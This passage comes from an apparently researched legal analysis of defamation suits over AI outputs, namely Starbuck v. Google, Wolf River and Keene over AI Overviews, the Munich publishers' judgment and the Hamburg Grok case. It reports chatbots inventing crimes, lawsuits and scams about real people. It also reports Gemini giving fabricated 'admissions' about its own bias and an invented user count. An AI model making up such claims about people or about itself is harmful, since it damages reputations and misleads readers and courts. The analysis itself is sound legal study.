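Fifteen of the 22 outputs appeared within nine days of the second letter. Even a careful company might need that long to investigate and change a model, although it could probably block answers about one person faster. The October outputs are better evidence for Starbuck, because Google had received the first letter at least two months earlier.

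Starbuck must also trace the knowledge to the people responsible for the publication. Google argued that he had written to its lawyers and not to the engineers in charge of the outputs. Adams was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing outputs, and she described building and managing these tools as "certainly a team effort". This leaves open whose knowledge counts, because a team can receive a warning without any one member both understanding it and having the power to act on it. Counting only what engineers knew would let a developer protect itself by never passing complaints on to them, while counting everything that anyone at the company received would make the requirement to identify responsible people mean very little.

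The 2023 and 2024 posts are weaker evidence because they concerned Bard and mostly different claims. Adams kept them in the case because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, so the two might share a defect. She also noted that courts treat fabricated sources as evidence of actual malice. That makes sense for a reporter, who knows when he has made up a source, but a model can generate a fake article without anyone knowing. The fake articles about Starbuck therefore prove little about anyone's state of mind until someone at Google learns of them.

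Google also argued that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding authority requiring a complaint to do so, but the question will matter later in the case, since it's hard to call a company reckless for failing to do something impossible. Starbuck alleges that competing chatbots check public sources before they answer, and that they refused to repeat the accusations when users asked about them. If he can prove this, he will have evidence of feasible alternatives, which Walters never offered.

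### The chatbot's account of itself

Starbuck's other theory of actual malice relies on a series of answers Gemini generated about itself in September 2025, which he calls admissions. The answers described "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disagreed with politically, and included the claim that the company wanted to silence Starbuck as a critic. The figure of 2,843,917 users came from the same series.

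These statements are poor evidence, because a language model generates statements about itself the same way it generates any others, by producing text that is likely to follow what came before. Gemini would have needed Google's usage records to count the people who had read something, and executives' emails or something similar to know what they wanted. Chatbots do not normally have access to either. The exact number doesn't show that Gemini counted anyone, because a model can make up a precise seven-digit figure as easily as a round one. The tests by Suzgun and colleagues also showed that assistants sometimes accept a false premise, so someone who keeps asking a chatbot why its maker is lying may well get an answer that agrees. Starbuck quotes Gemini's answers at length but not the conversation that led to them.

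His own complaint contains several examples of such statements being false. In 2023, Bard generated a claim that Google had apologised to him, which he says never happened. Gemma generated a retraction of its sexual abuse allegations, then a statement that the invented women had complained of "workplace mistreatment", and later new claims of sexual assault. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to distrust everything its assistants generate about him except the parts that help him.

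Gemini's supposed admission that it has "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck is more believable than the others, because the other outputs support it. Anyone can test the claim without relying on the admission, by asking Gemini about him repeatedly. An expert could also test for political bias by asking the same questions about many activists on the left and right and comparing the errors. Starbuck offers one such comparison, in which Bard wrote arguments for executing him but refused to write them for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. This comparison is better evidence than an admission, but one pair of answers from a model that Google has since replaced does not establish a pattern, let alone a deliberate one.

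Adams let the admissions stand because she could not rule them out before discovery. She wrote that people do not yet fully understand what these systems can do, so Gemini might conceivably be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately, a theory she called "sensational." Delaware judges do not have to accept unreasonable inferences, however, and she could probably have rejected this one based on what is already known about language models. The ruling also gives other plaintiffs a reason to question a chatbot until it produces an admission they can quote in a complaint.

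The claim of deliberate bias probably made little difference to the result, because the letters already gave Starbuck a reasonable theory of actual malice. The user count mattered more, because Adams used it to connect the 22 outputs to actual readers. It is particularly weak evidence for that connection, since Gemini generated the figure about its own answers and Starbuck attributes fifteen of the 22 outputs to Gemma. The opinion does not address this difference because Adams grouped the products as "Google AI" for simplicity.

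Starbuck does not seem to think the confession settles the matter. Fox News' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google, defamation suit* (2026) quotes a post he wrote after the ruling. He asked whether the cause was political bias, a rogue programmer, poisoned training or a negligently released product, and added, "We don't know the answers to those questions yet". Only some of these causes would help him, because he loses if Google was merely negligent.

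### What a win would correct

Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Pichai that Gemma, one of the models, had falsely claimed that Starbuck was accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its site for developers. In a second letter, Blackburn objected that outside developers still had copies of the model and had built them into their own products. The removal doesn't affect those copies or give anyone a true account of Starbuck.

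Starbuck is also asking for a permanent injunction to stop Google's AI from repeating any statement about him that the court finds defamatory. The Delaware Superior Court cannot ordinarily grant one, so if he wins at trial, he plans to ask for a transfer to the Court of Chancery or for the trial judge to be given that court's powers. He accepts that the order would have to be limited to statements the court had found false. It would therefore cover the claim about a 2002 shooting in a Nashville parking lot, but perhaps not a new accusation that the AI invented later. He does not request a notice to the people who read the false answers.

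## Wolf River Electric and Keene v. Google: search summaries and American immunity law

In *Walters*, the only reader of the false answer checked it and learned the truth. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, is suing Google and says that its customers believed a false AI Overview and cancelled their contracts. James Keene, a former FBI informant, is also suing Google and says that his friends and relatives read Overviews that described him as serving life for murder. Both cases raise an issue that neither OpenAI nor Google pressed in the earlier suits. Section 230 protects a search engine from liability for what other people's pages contain, but it is unclear whether it also protects the search engine's own summary of those pages.

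### A lawsuit the attorney general never filed

Wolf River's staff found the Overview around 2 September 2024. It described a nonexistent lawsuit, stating that the company "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" for deceptive sales practices, including tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees.

In its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (Wolf River Electric, 2025), Wolf River reviews the four web pages that Google listed as sources. Two describe a 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies and lenders, and neither mentions Wolf River. The others are a *Star Tribune* article about homeowners who faced hidden fees and a customer review on Angie's List. Wolf River says that neither of these reports a suit against it, but it does not say that the *Star Tribune* article omits the company. Google's system probably combined grievances about solar sales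 with the lawsuit against Wolf River's competitors.

Other searches produced different versions. In one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in April 2022 and the case was ongoing. In another, the suit dated from March 2024 and Wolf River was a lender, which it has never been. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches, so customers checking the rumour may have helped spread it.

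The details varied, but every version depended on the same false claim, that the attorney general had sued Wolf River. A single message correcting that claim would have covered every version, which should make notice simpler than in Starbuck's case, where the assistants kept inventing new accusers.

Late in 2024, Wolf River's sales representatives noticed that customers were cancelling. Former customers told the company they had backed out after finding the supposed lawsuit on Google, PPC Land reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes one example from the complaint, in which a customer with a $150,000 contract asked about the accusations on 5 March 2025. Wolf River's chief executive said they were false, but the customer cancelled anyway. Such a denial is weak evidence, since a company that had cheated people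 would probably deny it too.

### Why Wolf River is a stronger plaintiff than Walters

The Volokh Conspiracy describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. A private company normally has to prove only negligence, so it can win without showing that anyone at Google knew the claim was false. The cancellations also help show that a reasonable reader would take the answer as fact, the first issue Walters lost on, because customers who cancel a solar installation over an accusation have evidently taken it seriously.

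Wolf River also has a more promising negligence argument than Walters, who never showed how OpenAI could have prevented the error. Wolf River can argue that Google should have checked whether the pages cited for a claim about the company contained its name. Two of the four pages did not. Such a check sounds easy, but it might not have caught the other two pages, and an expert would need to test how many accurate summaries it would block.

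The amount of damages will be harder to prove. In a March 2025 letter, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. By June it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. These are large sums for a company that, according to Haynes Boone, has 200 employees. Google will presumably argue that some customers left because of genuine bad reviews or had second thoughts about an expensive purchase. The customer who blamed Google is good evidence for the loss of one $150,000 contract. To recover $100 million, Wolf River would need many more such customers or a convincing statistical estimate.

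The March letter did help Wolf River keep its case in state court. A company sued in another state's courts can often move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake, but it has only 30 days after learning that the case qualifies. Google waited until 9 June to move the case. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the letter had started the 30-day period and sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Large companies usually prefer federal judges, who have a reputation for dismissing more cases early. Bryan ruled only on the deadline, not on whether the Overview was defamatory.

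### Keene and the linked Wikipedia page

In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked undercover in prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that between 24 May and 27 June 2025 Google showed false Overviews to people who searched for his net worth or asked whether he was still alive. According to these Overviews, he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Each cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements. Google's system had probably confused Keene with Hall, since any account of one man's story mentions the other. Bing similarly merged two men's identities in *Battle v. Microsoft*, the dispute that went to arbitration.

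Keene complained to Google on 27 and 31 May, and again after 27 June. He says the company apologised each time and blamed its AI.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed Keene to sue over three of four Overviews. The fourth, which Durkin excluded, described Keene as "convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes much of the opinion.

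Google had argued in a January brief, described in Mealey's *Google* (2026), that ordinary users would not think Overviews conveyed facts because of their disclaimers. Durkin did not consider the disclaimers. Keene's complaint contained none, and his lawyer's test searches did not show one, so whether users saw a warning was a factual dispute for later.

Google also pointed out that anyone could click on the Wikipedia link and discover the mistake. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the Overview is summarising facts from the cited page, so the reader sees no need to look further. This seems right, and it applies beyond search, since most assistants that use retrieval now show their sources. A developer that adds citations to make answers more trustworthy can hardly argue that nobody would trust an answer without checking its sources.

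Durkin's explanation of why *Walters* did not apply is partly convincing. He contrasted a journalist who deliberately asked a chatbot to produce work, and saw many signs that it was failing, with an ordinary person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google and wants "factual information, not AI work product". The signs of failure are a good reason to treat the cases differently, but the choice of product is a weaker reason, since a person who asks ChatGPT for Keene's net worth also wants a fact.

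Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October, which adds several Overviews from 2026. One, dated 15 June, again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. If that date is right, Google was still showing essentially the same falsehood a year after he first complained. Others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". "Kingpin" may not help him much, because courts generally overlook exaggerations when the gist is true. The gun claim is more promising, because he says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons offence.

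Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only on certain subjects, so he must prove actual malice. Like Starbuck, he therefore needs to show what Google knew after he complained. The apologies could be very good evidence of that, depending on who sent them. An employee who looked at the Overview and agreed that it was false would have known exactly what was wrong, whereas an automatic reply would prove little. It is less clear how much money Keene wants. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the new complaint and "$250.000.000" on a later page, with full stops where the commas should be. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

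### A cancelled concert in Canada

Ashley MacIsaac, a Nova Scotia fiddler, had clear evidence that someone had believed an Overview. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with one that identified him as a sex offender, then cancelled his concert. It later apologised publicly, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. MacIsaac sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He said the Overview had falsely described him as being on the national sex offender registry and as having convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online.

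The case could have tested a rule much stricter than the American ones. In Canada, a defamation plaintiff does not ordinarily have to prove that the defendant was careless, and courts presume that the statement was false and caused damage. But MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July (105.9 The Region, 2026), so no court ruled on it.

### How Section 230 works

An American developer with immunity under Section 230 would not need to argue about disclaimers or apologies. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally held that a service keeps its immunity even if it leaves up a user's false post after someone complains. Keene's three complaints would therefore not remove the developer's immunity.

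The law's core sentence, which Reason quotes in full, applies only if the information came from "another information content provider". Google meets the other conditions, because a search engine is an online service and a defamation claim treats Google as a publisher. So the dispute is over whether someone else provided the information in an Overview.

The statute's definition of a provider includes anyone even partly responsible for the information. Taken literally, this would leave little of the immunity, because every website does something to its users' posts, if only by formatting them. Courts therefore ask whether the defendant contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the best-known example, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched people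 by their answers. A federal appeals court held that the site was partly responsible for any housing discrimination that resulted from those questions, but remained immune for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box.

In Wolf River's case, the defamatory part is the claim that the attorney general had sued the company. If the complaint describes the four pages correctly, none of them contained that claim, and Google's system added it. The same goes for the life sentence attributed to Keene. Under the material contribution test, Google should probably lose on both.

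The result might be different if a newspaper had wrongly reported the lawsuit and the Overview had repeated it. Google's model would have chosen the words, but the accusation would have come from the newspaper. Many summaries contain both claims taken from sources and claims the model introduced. One of the Wolf River Overviews described homeowners who felt pressured to sign contracts, which may well have come from genuine reviews, so a court might have to assess that Overview sentence by sentence.

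A ruling about the data broker LiveRamp suggests that even an accurate compilation can fall outside the immunity. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that LiveRamp compiled files on people for sale. The court treated the company as the provider of those files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them. If judges applied that reasoning to Overviews, Google could be responsible for a summary that accurately repeated someone else's mistake.

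### The case for covering summaries

The statute's definitions give developers some support. The services it covers include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. Justice Neil Gorsuch seems to have had these words in mind during the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he suggested, as GZERO Media reports, that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond digesting content and so loses protection. A remark during oral argument does not bind anyone. Google could argue that an Overview only digests content, but the definition only determines which companies count as services. It does not make everything they produce someone else's information. A text that adds a lawsuit against Wolf River is also a poor digest of four pages that report no such suit.

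Another argument treats the model as a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that the output of ad-writing software depends on what the advertiser asks for, and that the software works the same way whether or not the purpose is lawful. This argument has some force when a fraudster asks for a fraudulent ad, but very little when a user types "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", because the user has not supplied an accusation.

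Developers might also argue that models only rearrange text that other people wrote. Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, replies in the Daily Journal that this argument should fail if the plaintiff proves that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot generated it. She borrows Eugene Volokh's point that people also build their sentences from words they have read or heard and are still liable for libel.

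The purpose of Section 230 also counts against immunity for Google. When a user posts a lie on Facebook, the law protects Facebook, but the victim can still sue the user. Nobody else wrote that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, so immunity for Google would leave Wolf River with no one to sue. Google could fairly answer that it cannot check every Overview any more than Facebook can check every post, but the fault requirements of defamation law already keep developers from having to pay for every mistake.

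### What American courts have decided

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a defamatory AI summary. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) describes Section 230's application to tools that summarise or transform content as unresolved in the courts. A Munich court has rejected Google's attempt to use the comparable European protection for its AI Overviews, UTS (2026) reports.

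The closest American ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which concerned advertisements. People who lost money on Chinese penny stocks said scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate Facebook ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea but the language the tool added was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the scammers' ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the immunity covers text a model copies from its sources or its user but not text it creates.

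On that reading, Wolf River and Keene would both get past Section 230. Their position is arguably better than that of the *Bouck* plaintiffs, since the scammers in that case wanted the tool to produce a misleading ad. But *Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on the allegations alone, and it does not bind the judges in Minnesota or Illinois. Seeborg also dismissed the suit in June because, if Meta had helped make the false statements, the case was about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Defamation plaintiffs do not face this problem. Showing that Google created the statement helps them both defeat immunity and prove that Google published it.

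Meta had also argued that, because software had reviewed the ads, it did not know they were suspicious. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software for the job. Goldman objects that the judge passed too quickly over the difficult question of when a machine can be said to know something. Still, a plaintiff like Keene could use the remark to argue fault if Google answers that only an automated system read his complaints.

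A binding answer may take years. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in *California v. Meta*, that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity under Section 230. Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, arguing that it will force services into long and expensive lawsuits. A developer there that loses the immunity argument early would normally have to wait until the case ends to appeal, and many would rather settle.

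### Bills in Congress

In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have made clear that developers are not immune for content their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). The bill would have applied to reputational harm, but it would only have removed a defence. Wolf River would still have had to prove negligence, and Keene actual malice. If other judges follow *Bouck*, such a law would change little for accusations that an AI system invents. It would matter more for summaries that accurately repeat someone else's falsehood, because developers have their strongest claim to immunity in those cases.

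The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a federal product liability claim against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill's definition of harm appears to include injury to reputation as well as physical injury. If so, Wolf River could argue that an Overview with no check on its sources is a defective product. Public figures would probably gain less. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court required a famous preacher to prove actual malice even though the claim at issue was for emotional distress, not libel. A court would probably not let Keene avoid the same requirement by describing an Overview as a faulty product.

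The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Wolf River would ordinarily count as a third party, because the customers were the ones using Google. But "actions" suggests an AI agent that deletes a company's files or spends its money, and a court might not apply the word to a false sentence in a search summary. Unless the bill's sponsors define "actions" to include published statements, companies like Wolf River could not rely on it. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

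## The Munich publishers' case: the summary as Google's own statement

Wolf River still has to prove negligence, and perhaps get past Section 230, before an American court will order Google to do anything. Two publishers in Munich with a very similar complaint got an injunction about four months after they first saw a false AI Overview. On 28 May 2026 a regional court, the Landgericht München I, ordered Google to stop associating them with subscription scams. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), treats an Overview as Google's own statement and not as a display of other people's web pages. The publishers did not have to prove negligence, but they received no damages.

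### From the first search to the later warning

The larger publisher owns twelve imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The smaller one is its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes on technology and history. When people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 that search produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The full text, which LG München I reproduces, connected the shop with two other companies and listed the signs of the supposed scam: customers unknowingly took out paid subscriptions, digital content stayed locked after they had paid, and the firm kept changing its name so that nobody could trace it. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consult a lawyer. The same search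 on 26 January produced a different text, which also began with "Yes". It treated the shop's name as an alias of one of the other companies and described bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people could not remember.

Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the two companies, and Google offered no evidence of one. Its system had probably merged firms with similar names.

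On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, with a copy by email, demanding a binding promise not to repeat the claims. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still produced an Overview with similar main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

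Sometime before the judgment, the Overviews began telling users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company that came up in similar contexts. This is closer to a real correction than anything in the American cases. It is unclear how the change came about, as Google told the court only that a revision "through machine learning" had removed the disputed text.

### Six premises

German law distinguishes between two kinds of "interferer" with someone's rights. A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect one helps somebody else to cause it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, placed ordinary search engines in the indirect group. They have to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first sight. Google argued that the same rule covered its Overviews, since they summarise third parties' pages. The Munich court's reasons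 for disagreeing can be set out as six premises:

1. The Overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the question with "Yes", arranged the material under new headings and, on 20 January, added advice.
2. They contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
3. Only Google controls the system, because it chose to offer the AI and can change the algorithms.
4. Nobody needs an AI Overview to use the internet, since ordinary links already make it searchable.
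5. Google is able to check an Overview by comparing it with the pages behind it.
6. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, people harmed by other invented claims would have nobody to sue.

The wording, the unsupported claims and Google's control make the Overview Google's own statement. The other premises explain why the lenient rule for search engines should not apply to the Overview.

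The unsupported claims are the strongest part of the argument, and the court introduced them with "above all". If no website connected the publishers with the two companies, Google cannot have been passing on someone else's statement about that connection. This reasoning is close to the material contribution test that American courts apply under Section 230.

The point about wording is weaker on its own. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm Grünecker, objects that search engines have long used automated processes to rank, organise and present information. It treats as an open question whether writing the result in natural language should automatically make the provider responsible. The objection is reasonable if an Overview accurately summarises a newspaper's mistake, but much weaker if the Overview makes a new accusation.

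The Munich order also covers claims that may well have come from real websites. Google submitted reviews by customers who complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, and forum posts about unjustified payment reminders and changing company names. The court still prohibited the claims that the publishers ignored written enquiries and did not unlock paid content. It held that Google had made these claims its own by putting them in words that did not appear in the reviews. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

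This is the broadest part of the ruling, and it covers the situation where American developers have their best argument for immunity. The result is not outlandish, since a newspaper that stated the same things as fact based on a few anonymous reviews could also lose. But almost every paraphrase contains words that its source does not. The judgment leaves unclear whether an Overview could safely report that some reviewers complain about unanswered letters.

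Control is also less simple than the court's brief discussion suggests. Google controls the system, but nobody there chose the sentence about the two companies. Still, the others who might be held responsible had even less control. The law firm that wrote the cited article could not have known that Google would apply it to someone else. A developer might blame a user who asks a leading question, but here Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam".

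The premise that Overviews are inessential responds to the 2018 ruling, in which the Federal Court of Justice spared search engines a general duty to check because people could not sensibly use the internet without them. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, thinks this premise gives the reasoning its force, because the privilege no longer applies once the service is not indispensable. The premise may become harder to defend if people come to rely on AI answers as they came to rely on search engines. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they produced no evidence for it. A developer with good evidence might do better in another court.

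Whether checking is feasible depends on when Google has to do it. After a complaint, an employee can compare one Overview with the article it cites in a few minutes. Checking every Overview before anyone sees it would require another automated system, and the court heard no expert evidence about how well that would work. Such a system might have missed the error in the Overview of 26 January, which treated the shop's name as an alias of another company. If the system had made the same mistake, it could have accepted an article about that company as support for the accusations.

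The publishers had no one else to sue over the invented connection, which is a good reason to hold Google responsible for it. This reason is weaker for the customer complaints, because the publishers could have challenged the reviews or asked the review sites to remove them.

### Whether Google is responsible before anyone complains

The most difficult precedent for the publishers was a 2013 decision about autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for its suggestions because its own program produced them, but that it normally has to act only once it knows of a possible violation. Google is therefore not necessarily liable for its own text from the first time it appears.

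The Munich court replied that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an Overview formulates an answer. That is a real difference, since a user who sees "scam" next to a company's name may take it only as a sign that other people have searched for it. But the court added that a notice requirement might be worth considering for Overviews as well. It did not have to decide the point, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form.

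The judgment is therefore less clear than headlines about "direct liability" suggest. Its classification of Google as a direct interferer implies that Google is responsible for the first false Overview, before anyone has complained, but its remark about notice suggests that Google is responsible only after a complaint. A company that went to a German court without contacting Google first would be taking a risk.

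The court was much clearer about what Google must do after a complaint. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare the Overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. Grünecker suggests that this may matter more to search companies than attribution, which seems plausible. Google had argued that the letter of 2 February did not reveal an obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies. This might have been a good defence under the ordinary search engine rule, because most false claims about business relationships look possible. The Munich rule would have required Google to open the cited article, which did not mention the publishers.

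In *Starbuck*, the plaintiff has to use his letters to prove what the responsible people at Google knew. In the Munich case, a notice simply gives Google a reason to look into the claims, and the publishers do not need to show what anyone at Google thought about them.

### Why the publishers did not have to prove fault

The injunction is based on section 1004 of the German Civil Code. The section originally protected property owners, for example against a neighbour who keeps interfering with their land, and courts have long applied it to reputation by analogy. An injunction under it depends on who caused the interference and whether it is likely to happen again, not on whether that person was careless.

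This is because an injunction applies to future publication. If a newspaper prints a false accusation after a thorough investigation, it may not deserve to pay damages, but it has no good reason to print the accusation again next week. The rule is easy for a newspaper to follow, because an editor can leave the sentence out, but it is harder for an AI developer, whose system may repeat the claim without anyone deciding that it should.

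The court relied on this feature when it found a risk of repetition. Google pointed out that the disputed Overviews no longer appeared. But it had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if they came back, which is the usual way to remove that risk in Germany, and it said it could not rule out that the algorithms would generate the claims again. A developer that argues that its outputs are unpredictable will find it difficult to argue that a false one will not recur.

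Fault becomes relevant again if the claims return. Under the order, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or its managers face detention for up to six months, but German courts impose such penalties only for a culpable breach. Google would probably have a defence if it had taken every reasonable precaution and the claim still reappeared in an unusual search, but a poor one if it had done nothing.

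The publishers would also ordinarily need to prove intent or negligence to get damages. A German plaintiff with cancelled contracts like Wolf River's would have to prove the same, which Walters could not do. The Munich ruling helps such a plaintiff attribute the summary to Google, but it does not show that Google was negligent.

### Links, labels and the Digital Services Act

Google argued that users can see from the links that an Overview summarises other people's pages. Its lawyer added at the hearing that users know they should not trust AI output blindly and can check it. In response, LG München I relied on a press law rule that a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts apply the same rule to short teasers on websites. An Overview is also complete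 in itself, and the court saw no reason why an ordinary user would check it.

The court also noticed a contradiction in Google's position, since Google presents Overviews as a way to save time, but they would save very little if everyone also had to read all the linked pages. This is close to Judge Durkin's view in *Keene* that a citation makes readers less likely to check.

The court said less about explicit warnings. The label identified the text as an AI Overview, and a three-dot menu offered further information, but the court found that nothing in the text itself indicated it might be unreliable. It therefore did not have to consider a prominent warning like the one under ChatGPT's text box in *Walters*. Its reasoning suggests that such a warning would not have helped Google much, because readers' ability to discover an error does not normally excuse the person who made it.

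Google's other defence relied on the EU's Digital Services Act. Articles 4 to 6 exempt services from liability for information that they merely transmit, store temporarily to speed up transmission, or host. In all three cases, the information must come from a user of the service. A host keeps its exemption only if it does not know about the illegal content or removes it promptly after finding out.

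These exemptions did not protect Google because it had produced the Overview itself, which went beyond hosting. Article 6(4) also allows courts to order even an exempt host to end or prevent a violation, so Google could still have faced an injunction if it had won the argument about hosting. The exemption would matter more in a claim for damages. Other EU legislation played almost no part in the case because data protection law protects individuals, not companies, and the court found that the AI Act offered at most a complaint to a regulator.

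### Opinions nobody held, and two refused requests

Some of the prohibited claims were statements of fact, for example that the publishers could not be reached by telephone. The court classified others as opinions, including the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices. German constitutional law protects even harsh and poorly argued opinions, and Google can in principle rely on that protection. The court still prohibited the claim about dubious practices, mainly because it rested on the false connection with the other companies.

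The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion. Nobody at Google had formed a view about the publishers, so the judges treated the Overview chiefly as a commercial service. Google therefore has a speaker's responsibilities but only part of a speaker's protection. This is defensible, because a company can publish a statement that none of its employees believes and still be the only one able to withdraw it. But free speech law also protects readers, and the court paid little attention to their interest in hearing about companies that really do mistreat customers. If developers get less protection than a human reviewer for the same criticism, they have a reason to leave it out.

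The court refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. Many respectable companies use debt collectors, so the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. The publishers had to show that it was false, but their sworn statement did not mention the claim.

The other request concerned the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions dubiously and collected debts. The court wrote that neither Overview contained this statement and that it was at most a conclusion readers might draw. This appears to be a mistake, because the Overview of 20 January, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning people who deal with the shop about "a known scam" that sells subscriptions dubiously and collects debts. The court may have thought that this sentence described the scam and not the publishers, but it did not say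 so. The refusal probably makes little practical difference, since the order separately prohibits the accusation that the publishers run scams.

Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and failed to get the order limited to Germany. The order covers the two Overviews shown in the judgment, but German courts normally extend such orders to later statements with essentially the same meaning. A reworded version of the scam story would therefore probably violate it, while an unrelated accusation would require a new case. Google does not have to publish a correction or contact anyone who read the false account.

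### Hamburg: an undefended claim about Grok

A Hamburg court held a developer responsible for an assistant's statement before the Munich court did. On 6 August 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied publicly to a user of the social network X, listing the campaign group Campact among organisations that depended heavily on state funding. It also stated that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Private donations fund the group, according to *LG Hamburg*, a report by the German technology news site heise. On 23 September the court prohibited xAI from spreading Grok's claim.

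The order in LG Hamburg (2025) deals with attribution in two sentences. It holds xAI responsible for what appears on the Grok account on X because xAI operates the account and, by presenting the statements there, had at least made them its own. The judges also rejected the idea that people would not take an AI's posts as factual. In their view, users were more likely to believe Grok's answers because Grok itself had claimed they were based on facts.

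The reasoning is persuasive for a post on a company's own account, but it is little help with harder cases. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing about whether the claim was true. The judges ruled without a hearing and did not ask whether Grok had invented the claim or found it on a website. A developer that contested the case might have made them consider the questions that took up most of the Munich judgment.

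Campact also had an advantage that most people lack, because the exchange was publicly visible on X. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that this is how the group discovered the claim. If the user had asked Grok in a private chat, Campact would probably never have known. Grok later answered correctly when heise asked whether taxes fund Campact, but one test cannot show that xAI had fixed the problem however the question is phrased.

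### Frankfurt: an error that the next lines corrected

A Frankfurt case from the same month shows how much can depend on the rest of the answer. A group of surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement that said surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. In fact, they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The group feared the description would frighten patients away and relied on competition law, which prohibits dominant companies from unreasonably obstructing other businesses.

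The surgeons lost on 10 September 2025. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the court's finding that the Overview was "ultimately not false", because the bullet points that followed explained that the operation loosens the ligaments. But the court considered it "entirely possible" that a false Overview could be an unreasonable obstruction, so a company harmed by a clearer error might win on this basis.

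This approach is compatible with Munich's, although it looks more generous to Google, since the Munich court did not expect users to look beyond the Overview. Readers can reasonably be expected to finish an answer before drawing damaging conclusions from it, but not to check its sources. The Frankfurt correction appeared in the same short text, a few lines below the misleading sentence, whereas Munich users would have had to open a law firm's article and notice that it was about somebody else.

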